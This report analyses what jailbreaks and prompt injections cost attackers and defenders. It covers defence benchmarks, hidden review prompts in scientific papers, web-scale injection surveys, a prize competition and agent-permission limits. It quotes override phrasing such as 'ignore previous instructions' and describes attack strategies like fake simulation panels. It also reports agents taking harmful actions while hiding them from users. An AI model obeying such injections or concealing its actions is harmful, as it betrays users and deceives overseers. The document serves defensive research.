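An unclaimed bounty suggests that finding a winning attack costs more than the reward only if enough capable people tried. OpenAI requires participants to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the April offer paid the full amount only to the first winner. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning $25,000 should spend no more than $2,500 worth of effort, so the reward is larger than the value of the work each participant has reason to do.

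Bounties also cover only part of the market. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, two other companies had the weakest safeguards.

### Gains from training and gains from filters

The leaderboard and AISI's hours measure whole systems, so they can't separate the effort added by the model's own training from the effort added by the filters around it. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of defence on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, against seven attacks that work over several turns or attempts.

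Their own defence, TRACE, trains the model to reason about the whole conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, rates an innocent and a hostile reading of what the user wants, and then answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses.

The researchers calculated cost per success as the average effort per request divided by the share of requests broken. They measured effort in turns, attempts or rounds of rewriting, depending on the attack. Because these units differ, the researchers divided each result by the cost per success on the undefended model. The table gives the resulting multiples, along with the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model still answered in full. The undefended model answered 93% of these requests in full.

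| Defence | Kind | Median rise in cost | Range | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Filter | 1.7 times | 1.0–4.8 | 90% |
| NBF | Filter | 1.5 times | 1.1–31 | 88% |
| X-Guard | Training | 2.0 times | 1.6–3.1 | 88% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | Training | 3.9 times | 1.1–5.2 | 79% |
| STAIR | Training | 4.6 times | 1.6–8.1 | 53% |
| TRACE | Training | 6.5 times | 3.1–122 | 93% |

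The 122-fold rise depends on just two successes. It comes from ICON, an attack that presents harmful requests in authoritative-looking settings. ICON's success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, or two of 120 test requests, and a third success would have cut the multiple to about 80. The median rise of 6.5-fold is a better guide. On the two attacks that TRACE hadn't seen in training, the rise was 3.1-fold and 6.5-fold.

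TRACE also made an automated attack with single messages harder. The average number of attempts per request, capped at ten, rose from 3.5 to 8.0, and the share of requests on which the attack succeeded fell from 90.8% to 38.3%. Attempts per success therefore rose about fivefold, from 3.9 to 20.9. The same training on Qwen3 8B raised attempts per success about 15-fold.

Training did better than filters in this comparison, but the filters were weak. Llama Guard 3 was designed for individual messages, and the researchers had to adapt it to conversations. They also didn't test an attacker who knows how TRACE works, and they acknowledge that such an attacker could try to manipulate its reasoning or avoid the signs it checks for.

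The defender pays for TRACE on every turn. The model wrote an average of 251 tokens of reasoning per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, that would cost about 1 cent and 2 cents per turn. Since nearly all conversations are harmless, they would account for almost all of the cost.

The filters around commercial models are stronger than those in the table. FAR.AI attributes the best results on its leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences, including the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These are guard models that Anthropic trains on written rules about what is allowed. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that the first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and made it refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

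Anthropic later greatly reduced the computation its filters need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a light classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to one that needs more computation. The system uses a fortieth of the computation of the paper's baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 requests per million. The first version refused an additional 3,800 per million.

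These savings don't directly raise the attacker's costs, but they let a provider screen all its traffic instead of only the riskiest part. They apply only to the filters, so they don't help protect a model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker who runs such a model himself can leave the filters out.

### The missing prices for long prompts

None of these measurements varies the length of the prompt. Shah and colleagues came closest by comparing padding with repeated tries on a fixed budget, but they measured the budget in input tokens rather than dollars.

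Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula for a template attack counts the tokens in the target's answer but not those in the prompt, so it would need a change before it could measure the cost of attacks with long prompts. The omission makes little difference for short prompts. But with an answer of 250 tokens, the formula would give the same result for a many-shot prompt of 70,000 tokens as for a single sentence, even though the target would have to process about 280 times as many tokens as the formula counts.

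FAR.AI's method needs no such change because it uses the actual price of each attempt. The table shows what it would cost on Claude Fable 5.2 to confirm that one candidate is universal, with 103 requests and 1,000-token answers.

| Prompt (tokens) | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4.94 | $4.16 |
| 70,000 | $62 | $6.67 |
| 500,000 | $416 | $22 |

Without caching, a longer prompt makes a universal jailbreak much more expensive to confirm. With caching, a prompt 500 times as long costs only about five times as much, because the same text precedes every request. The saving applies to many-shot prompting but not to padding that follows the request, which would be billed at the prices in the middle column.

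Researchers could afford to measure this. Repeating the first stage of FAR.AI's random search with 70,000-token prompts would take 40,000 attempts per model. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the input would cost about $22,000 without caching. If each candidate's 40 requests shared a cached beginning, the cost would fall to about $1,250, less than FAR.AI spent on either Grok or Gemini.

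## Observations of real attacks

Experiments show what an attack could achieve and what resources it would take, but not whether anyone attempts it. Only the provider sees the prompts of real jailbreakers. Injections are easier to observe because the attacker has to leave the text where a model will read it. Researchers have looked for them in scientific papers and on the public web.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

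In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers to influence reviewers who used a language model. The text was white or microscopic, so people would overlook it but a model given the file would read it. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*, which adds that *Nature* independently found 18 such papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) also counts 18 and gives the wording of each instruction.

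| What the hidden text asked for | Papers | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| A positive review | 10 | 9–18 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 | 19 |
| Both | 2 | 38 |
| A review that follows a detailed, favourable outline | 3 | About 140 |

Seven papers contained the same nine words, telling the model to ignore all previous instructions and give only a positive review. Lin takes the repetition as a sign that authors copied the text from one another. If so, most of them did not have to develop the attack themselves. Even the longest instruction would make up less than 0.2% of a research paper PDF, which Anthropic estimates at 125,000 tokens.

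The count is a minimum. Lin searched arXiv, where computer scientists post papers before publication, for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW", and would have missed other wordings. Authors can also include the instruction in the version they submit to a conference and delete it before posting the paper publicly. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers. More than a year later, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) still relied on Lin's count. It also describes rewriting papers to raise their scores, which no search for hidden text would catch. In one experiment, rewrites that left the scientific content unchanged raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average.

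Nobody has shown that any of the 18 papers got a better review. The hidden text could have helped only if a reviewer gave the paper to a model, and its effect would also have depended on what the reviewer asked for. When Lin explicitly asked a model for a critical review, the hidden text made no difference.

A co-author at the South Korean university KAIST called the hidden prompt in the team's paper inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the Nikkei report in the AI Incident Database. The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025) reported that the National University of Singapore said a paper by its researchers had been withdrawn from peer review and that it was looking into the matter. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin rejects this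 defence because a genuine trap would ask for something that reveals the reviewer's use of AI without helping the author.

ICML's organisers found a handful of hidden prompts in papers they had already accepted for the 2025 conference. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls such prompts scientific misconduct, but the organisers did not revoke the acceptances because the conference was about a week away. They reported the authors to the oversight committee and board instead. Another conference, ICLR, classed hidden instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 policy, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). The risk of being caught is the only substantial deterrent for an author considering this attack, and such policies strengthen it.

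### The organisers' own injections

ICML permits hidden prompts meant to detect reviewers who use AI, and in 2026 its organisers put one in every submitted paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes the method. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a model almost certainly wrote any review that contained both.

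The conference's organizers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They found 795 reviews that broke this agreement, about 1% of all reviews submitted, and a person checked each one. The organizers then rejected 497 papers because the author required to review in return for each submission had broken the agreement.

In this case, an instruction buried in a full-length paper demonstrably caused losses, although it only asked for two phrases to be included in the review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The success rate on real reviews is unknown, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model and removed the phrases. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless offenders.

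Unlike an ordinary attacker, the organisers could put an instruction in every paper and read every review to see whether it had worked. Their request was also harmless, so models were less likely to refuse it. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would obey an instruction to send someone a private file.

The organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts the same way in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports complaints that the practice erodes trust.

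### Surveys of the public web

Khodayari and colleagues provide the fullest count of injections on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches. After they removed tutorials, news articles and other text that only discussed injections, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample.

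Two search engines for internet-connected servers, Censys and Shodan, raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites. The table shows the aims of these injections, some of which had more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
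| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these serve more to keep programs out than to attack them. Site owners had placed about 80% of those in the Common Crawl sample, and the usual target was a program that collects web pages in bulk. Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine were aimed at the developer's instructions and four at other secrets.

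The injections took little effort to make, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. They also lasted a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection.

However, the injections seldom worked. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, the models followed them in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed commercial models followed them in 5 of 800 runs. The highest rate was 8%, for small open models that received only the plain text of the page. Without the page's code, a model has no evidence that the page's author hid the instruction from human readers. The test involved no tools, so it didn't measure how often an agent would do something harmful.

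Nearly all the injections (99%) were direct instructions to the model to abandon its task, partly because many of the phrases used to search for injections are themselves such instructions. The search could miss subtler attacks, such as the false claims of authority that worked best in LongPIBench. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that crude injections are common than that sophisticated ones are rare.

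Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It looked for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, and many of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

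The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so this could mean a rise from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Some of the coverage was much more alarming than the findings. AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) said that public web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents, although Google had reported only attempts.

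The security company Forcepoint published findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, it found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money, and another with instructions meant to steer agents towards a donation link on the payment service Stripe. A third injection appeared on many sites and may have been a test of which AI systems were vulnerable. Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint thought that templates shared between sites suggested organised tooling. Forcepoint sells protection against such attacks, and a few examples don't show how common the attacks are.

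All these surveys leave out places where an attack would be more valuable. Common Crawl contains little social media and nothing behind a login. It also doesn't contain emails or company documents, which agents with access to private data often read. A site can also show an injection only to AI visitors and a harmless page to everyone else.

### A competition with prizes

Competitions attract more skilled attackers than the typical web page does, and the organisers can count failed attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest run by Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an injection had to make an agent take a harmful action, such as inserting a back door into a program. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's answer also had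 to give the user no sign of it.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The table gives the rates for five of the models.

| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 |

Participants got Gemini to fail at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and got Opus to fail in 13. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

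The sponsors paid about $4.60 in prize money per successful attack, which does not measure what an attack cost to develop. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Some participants may have cared more about practice or reputation than money.

The rates are probably higher than outsiders would achieve in real attacks. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing the injection, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and saw the result at once. The organisers also had the providers turn off their filters. A real attacker would first have to find out what the target agent was doing and which tools it had. On the other hand, participants had only one turn to influence the agent, and Dziemian and colleagues didn't study attacks that build up over several turns.

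Some attacks were easy to reuse. With one template, attackers told the agent that it was in a simulation and showed it a fake control panel. The template worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks that the researchers collected from Opus worked on 44 to 81% of tries against each of the other models, but none of those collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker who puts in the large one-time effort to break the most robust model therefore gets a method that works on many others.

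Newer models may resist attacks better. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although participants had developed some of them on the older model. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest, co-wrote the paper, and Gray Swan sells safety testing. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which limits possible bias in the ranking.

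### What attackers have gained

There is much less evidence of profit than of attempts. Help Net Security mentions no completed payment from the PayPal page. The attacker needed only a web page and some text, so nearly any income would cover the cost. But the page earns money only if agents that can make payments read it. If it worked as often as the surveyed injections did on closed commercial models, about 0.6% of the time, each payment would take about 160 visits from such agents. The number is probably higher, because getting a model to spend money should be harder than getting it to change a summary.

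Many of the best-known cases of exposed data are demonstrations. Dziemian and colleagues write that injections have been widely shown to work in real products, and most of the reports they cite are by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. He showed, for example, that an injection could extract personal information from Microsoft Copilot and plant lasting spyware instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Counting such demonstrations as attacks would overstate the losses so far, because they show that a product was vulnerable and roughly what an attacker could have taken, but not that a criminal took anything. The deletion of Summer Yue's emails doesn't count as an attack either, since nobody attacked her agent.

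Real losses may also go unnoticed. When agents in the competition took the harmful action, their answers also passed the remaining tests, mainly the test of hiding what had happened, in 24% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If real agents behave similarly, many victims would see no sign of the attack in the agent's reply and would have to inspect its log of actions, which few people do when a task seems to have gone well.

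### Whether real attackers use length

Nearly all the injections found so far are short. Most of those in scientific papers had fewer than 40 words, and the most common templates on the web are one or two sentences long.

The competition is a better test because participants could try anything that fitted in the space they controlled and, since Gray Swan ran the models, the price of tokens is unlikely to have discouraged long injections. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and none involved adding large amounts of harmless text. The closest was repeating an instruction so that it would dominate the model's attention. Participants used this strategy in 2,297 attempts, less than 1% of the total. It succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% for fake reasoning, the most successful strategy, and 3.4% for impersonating someone in authority. In the published example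 of repetition, the instruction appears only a few times, far too few to fill a context window.

Attackers can still benefit from surrounding text that they didn't write for the attack. Someone who puts a nine-word instruction in their scientific paper would have written the rest of the paper anyway, and in LongPIBench that surrounding text was enough to weaken several defences.

These observations do not cover jailbreaks. A user who fills a prompt with hundreds of harmful examples leaves no trace on the public web, so only providers could count how often this happens.

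Those who deliberately use length are mostly website owners who want to keep AI agents away. In their survey, Khodayari and colleagues found 1,023 injections on 1,018 sites with instructions for the model to repeat a piece of text indefinitely. Google found a page designed to lure AI readers to a second page, which sent them an endless stream of text. Both are attempts to waste the visitor's resources, like the hostile tools that run up a victim's bill. A site owner who only wants to drive off unwelcome visitors doesn't need to profit from this.

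If an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 kept reading the endless page until its million-token context window was full, its owner would pay $8. The site owner would pay only to send the text.

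## Where spending on model robustness changes what attackers do

Little is known about how often real attackers use long contexts, so a developer deciding how much to spend on model-level robustness, meaning resistance trained into the model itself, has to reason from what attacks cost and earn. Making attacks fail more often reduces harm even if no attacker gives up. It deters only attackers who are already close to breaking even, pay for their failed attempts, have no cheap alternative and can't spread their costs over many uses.

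### How the four attacks compare

| Attack | Who pays for the tokens | Effect of a longer window on cost per success | Effect of robustness training | Main substitutes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | The attacker, or the operator of a free chatbot | Rises with the window, if the application lets rules drop out | Protects general norms but not a developer's own rules | Buried injection | Spend on application design instead |
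| Many-shot prompting | The jailbreaker | Falls, because more examples fit | Can multiply the number of examples needed | Attacks over several turns, weaker models | Worthwhile if the training also covers the substitutes |
| Padding | The jailbreaker | Falls mainly for requests that short prompts never get through | Promising, but untested near a million tokens | Many short tries, weaker models | Rarely deters by itself |
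| Buried injection | Whoever runs the model that reads the text | Falls where length weakens the defences | Cuts the success rate, though less reliably in long documents | Other agents that read the same text | Deters where readers are few and the prize is small |

Robustness training helps least against overflow attacks, which use long input to push a model's rules out of its context window, because the model can't follow rules that are no longer there. Developers can instead reject over-long input or restore the rules after each summary of the conversation. Either measure costs almost nothing and is likely to work better against these attacks than any amount of spending on training.

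Training a model to resist many-shot prompting can force attackers to make each prompt several times longer and pay for the extra tokens. But they can switch to multi-turn attacks, which worked better in tests of commercial models, so the training has to cover those too.

Longer windows also raise the defender's costs. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI pointed out that long training conversations are expensive and that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. A developer who trained a model on short attacks and then enlarged its window would have to pay for more training or leave the model untrained against attacks that use the longest prompts.

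Sending more short prompts is an even closer substitute for padding. If training stopped only padding, most jailbreakers would switch methods and get the same results. Such training would matter more to attackers who fear detection, because padding lets them make fewer attempts.

When a prompt injection is hidden in text that agents read, the attacker pays for none of the tokens, so making prompts longer or more expensive doesn't raise the attacker's costs. Training models to resist injections can still make effective wording harder to find and increase the number of agents that must read it before the attack becomes profitable.

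### A $14,200 jailbreak and a $58 one

FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with its tools would have to spend more than $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. If the jailbreak cost exactly that and the attacker used it 1,000 times, each use would cost $14.20 plus tokens, which wouldn't stop a criminal who earns $100 each time.

But each universal jailbreak that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 cost about $58, or 6 cents a use if it is used 1,000 times. If Grok's answers are good enough for an attacker's purpose, he will use Grok, and the other developers' spending will only have changed which company's model he misuses. The two prices are calculated differently, which exaggerates the gap, but a fairer comparison would lead him to the same choice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that safety across the industry depends largely on the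 least robust of the capable models an attacker can reach.

An attacker can have reason not to switch to a less robust model if it is also less capable. If he plans 1,000 uses, he should pay to attack the more robust model when each of its answers is worth at least $14.14 more to him. For ten uses, the difference must be about $1,414 per answer. If only the more robust model can do the job, he must pay the full cost of attacking it or give up, so its developer's spending on robustness has the greatest effect in this case. The developers of the most capable models therefore have the most to gain from robustness.

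Such a lead may not last. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that other developers were probably three to six months behind OpenAI, and certainly less than a year. The most capable models also don't reliably have the best safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks in AISI's tests, so an attacker has a fair chance of finding a model that is both capable and poorly defended.

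Attackers would have less reason to jailbreak a strong model if doing so made it less capable. Gleave cites an experiment in which accuracy fell by up to 92% after researchers jailbroke models trained to refuse mathematics questions. Newer models lose much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on tasks that required recall. The strongest known jailbreak against commercial filters caused almost no loss.

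Given this result, the developer of a robust model can't count on jailbreaking to degrade the model's answers enough to deter attackers. But the model will probably still be more capable than weaker ones after jailbreaking, so some attackers will still have to face its safeguards. Its lead may be smaller than the figures for Haiku and Opus suggest, because a poorly defended model may need only a simple jailbreak that does little damage to its answers.

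Account bans discourage attackers from switching models only if the provider with weaker safeguards imposes them, because bans by the more robust provider make the other model more attractive. Bans are also currently easy to evade. Anthropic doesn't let people in China open accounts, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has one through resellers.

He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500, which needs no identity check. A banned user would lose whatever he hadn't yet spent. If the provider of the $58 model did this and an attacker lost nearly the whole deposit at each ban, the provider would have to catch him about once every 35 uses to add $14 to the cost of each use and remove the price advantage. Catching him once every 1,000 uses would add only 50 cents.

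Quick patching limits the number of uses over which an attacker can spread the cost of finding a jailbreak.

| Uses before the provider fixes it | Cost per use, $14,200 jailbreak | Cost per use, $58 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,420 | $5.80 |
| 50 | $284 | $1.16 |
| 1,000 | $14.20 | $0.06 |

Patching after 50 uses makes the expensive jailbreak unprofitable for most criminals but barely affects the cheap one. The provider of the weaker model would have to patch each jailbreak after about four uses to raise its cost to $14.20 a use. Patching therefore helps developers most when their models are already hard to break, and it can't replace that robustness.

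Gleave compares a jailbreak for a well-defended model to an unknown software flaw, because attackers can exploit either one quietly for a while but lose it once they use it widely. The quick fix is usually to retrain the filters, which is cheap, while retraining the main model is slow and expensive.

A fix may also block only one wording of a jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because providers patch them, so it reworded them. Its expert's variants included hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok, so blocking one would have changed little. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

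### What open-weight models do to the argument

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't ban an attacker's account or make the attacker install patches. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that AISI found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

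*AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful test requests and the sample answers on which the team based its scoring guides.

If an open-weight model can do what an attacker wants, the robustness of closed models hardly affects him. Three hours of expert work cost $300 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, and anyone who copies the method pays almost nothing. Groups also teach methods to their own members. Gleave cites Cambridge research that found that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members of different cells to jailbreak models.

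Spending on a closed model's robustness therefore achieves the most where the model is more capable than every open-weight one. In biology, for example, all four closed models on FAR.AI's leaderboard withstood attacks, so an attacker refused by one would gain little by trying the other three, but could still turn to an open-weight model. Gleave expects misuse to shift to open-weight models if all American developers adopt the best current safeguards, and he thinks the main benefit of those safeguards is to give society time to prepare.

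Developers of open-weight models can also make attacks harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. A jailbreak can't extract detailed knowledge that a model never acquired, although someone with enough data and computing power could train the model on the missing material. This approach suits biology better than cybersecurity, because attack software has much in common with ordinary code.

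### An injection on a page that agents read

The next example uses invented figures, except for the starting success rate of 61%, which is what the best simple attack achieved on GPT-5.6 in LongPIBench. Suppose it costs an attacker $10 to plant an injection on a web page, and each success is worth $5 to him. To break even, he needs

readers = $10 / (success rate × $5)

| Success rate | Agents that must read the page |
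|---|---|
| 61% | 4 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 |

Training that cuts the success rate from 61% to 1% raises the number of readers an attacker needs to break even from 4 to 200. On a page that only 50 agents will read, his expected income falls from about $152 to $2.50, so planting the injection no longer pays. On a page with 10,000 readers, it falls from $30,500 to $500. He still makes a profit of $490, so the training doesn't deter him, but it prevents more than 98% of the thefts.

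Two hundred readers may not be many, because an injection can stay online for a long time. If four agents read it each week, it would reach two hundred in about a year.

The example also assumes that every agent uses the more robust model. If half the readers of a public page run a model that follows an injection 1% of the time and half run one that follows it 61% of the time, the average is 31%, and the attacker needs only seven readers. One developer's training protects its own customers but does little to keep injections off the page. The attacker doesn't have to switch targets, as a jailbreaker would, because the same text reaches agents running every model.

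Training can also make a working injection harder to find. If finding one that works 1% of the time costs $1,000, an attacker who puts it on a single page needs 20,200 readers to break even. An attacker who puts the same text on 100 pages needs only 400 readers per page, and that number falls back toward 200 as the attacker adds more pages.

None of this helps much when a successful attack is worth a lot of money. If one company's agent could leak a file worth $50,000, an injection that works 1% of the time is worth an average of $500 per attempt. An attacker could then afford to write a separate message for every employee.

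### Is a higher price enough?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't aim for perfect robustness. Security engineers have traditionally judged a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. A weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it takes less effort than the result is worth. Making attacks difficult enough to deter realistic attackers could then be as effective as making them fail.

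FAR.AI partly supports this view, saying that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. Gleave spent much of a decade arguing that attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders have it, at least where someone wants detailed help with a harmful request, because the attacker has to keep the model complying for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor.

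Attackers take the cheapest route, so the cost that matters is the lowest among all the methods and models they can use. A defence that raises the cost of one attack may leave that lowest cost unchanged, or even reduce it. Safety training made Qwen3 4B more expensive to attack with templates but cheaper to attack with GCG. Measured costs may also be too high, since Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers could beat 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

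Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects to relying on success rates at all. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) wrote that catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. Attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways and keep trying until a version gets through.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director there, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form became a command to a database. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by making databases treat such text strictly as data, but language models have no equivalent setting. David C concludes that some risk will always remain, and that a language model may be a bad choice for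 a system that can't tolerate it.

By June 2026, Willison (2026) accepted that training seemed to make injections much harder. He still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, we could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,000 works. The thief in the invented example would then need at least 4,000 readers, which rules out most pages. The owner of an agent that could wipe a company's records might still consider a one in 2,000 chance of success far too risky.

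Willison's standard is therefore right for rare disasters but too strict for small thefts. A filter that stopped 95% of otherwise successful injections would raise the number of readers the thief needs from 4 to 66. Many pages would no longer be worth attacking, even though the filter would not meet Willison's standard.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Both Willison and David C would rather restrict the agent, so that an injection achieves little even when the model obeys it. This lowers the value of a success in the break-even formula. Suppose the invented agent had to ask its owner before every payment, and this cut the average value of a success from $5 to 5 cents. If the model still obeyed 61% of the time, the attacker would need 328 readers to break even. If the success rate also fell to 1%, the attacker would need 20,000.

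Willison advises users never to give one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out. David C recommends that an agent that reads someone's text have no more privileges than that person, a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools. Willison also quotes a paper on design patterns that goes further, proposing that untrusted text should never be able to trigger an action with serious consequences.

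CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, enforces such limits with ordinary software. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it leaves the model unchanged and adds a layer that checks each tool call against rules about where the data came from. Because the layer doesn't have to recognise an injection, a longer document shouldn't make it less effective, as happens with most of the filters and training methods tested so far. But the agent writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and features of that language make it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

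How often an attack succeeds can depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. In a system that worked through a graphical interface, with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two settings differed in several ways, so the restrictions may not explain the whole gap, but it was much larger than the difference the safeguards made.

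Companies seem to have reached the same conclusion about their own products. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers showed that a prompt injection could steal data. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data could take out.

Limits work less well when the attack stays within the agent's job. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the reviews and product details of a simulated online shop and had two browser agents shop there. The injections succeeded 71% of the time with one agent and 79% with the other when they promoted a product similar to the one the user wanted. The rates were 31% and 28% when they promoted a product from another category, and 6% and 28% when they asked for something other than a purchase.

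Limiting an agent's permissions does not stop attacks that misuse the permissions it needs. An attacker can get a shopping agent to buy the wrong coffee machine, or get an assistant that reviews papers or ranks job applicants to write a favourable sentence. Asking for the user's approval may not help either, because the choice looks plausible to the user. In these cases the model's own judgement is the main defence, and training it may help more than adding further limits.

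Limits on tools cannot stop most jailbreaks either, since the jailbreaker usually wants the model's answer itself. Someone also has to design these limits, and Willison notes that neither CaMeL nor the design patterns help people who connect tools to an assistant themselves. Robustness training helps those people without any effort on their part.

### Who bears the loss

In the shopping tests, injections succeeded in 42 to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and its model. Attacks on sellers, such as malicious cancellations and distorted ratings, succeeded in 57 to 60% of runs. Attacks on users, such as unwanted purchases and leaks of personal data, succeeded in about half of runs.

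Attacks aimed at the user disrupted the task he had given the agent in only 19% of runs, so he often had no reason to notice them. A rival seller who loses a sale is even less likely to find out why. Wang and colleagues also counted every attack on a user or a seller as harming the shopping platform, for example by bypassing its rules on who may do what. They tested only one kind of business and no defences, so their figures indicate how losses might be distributed but don't measure how much robustness would prevent.

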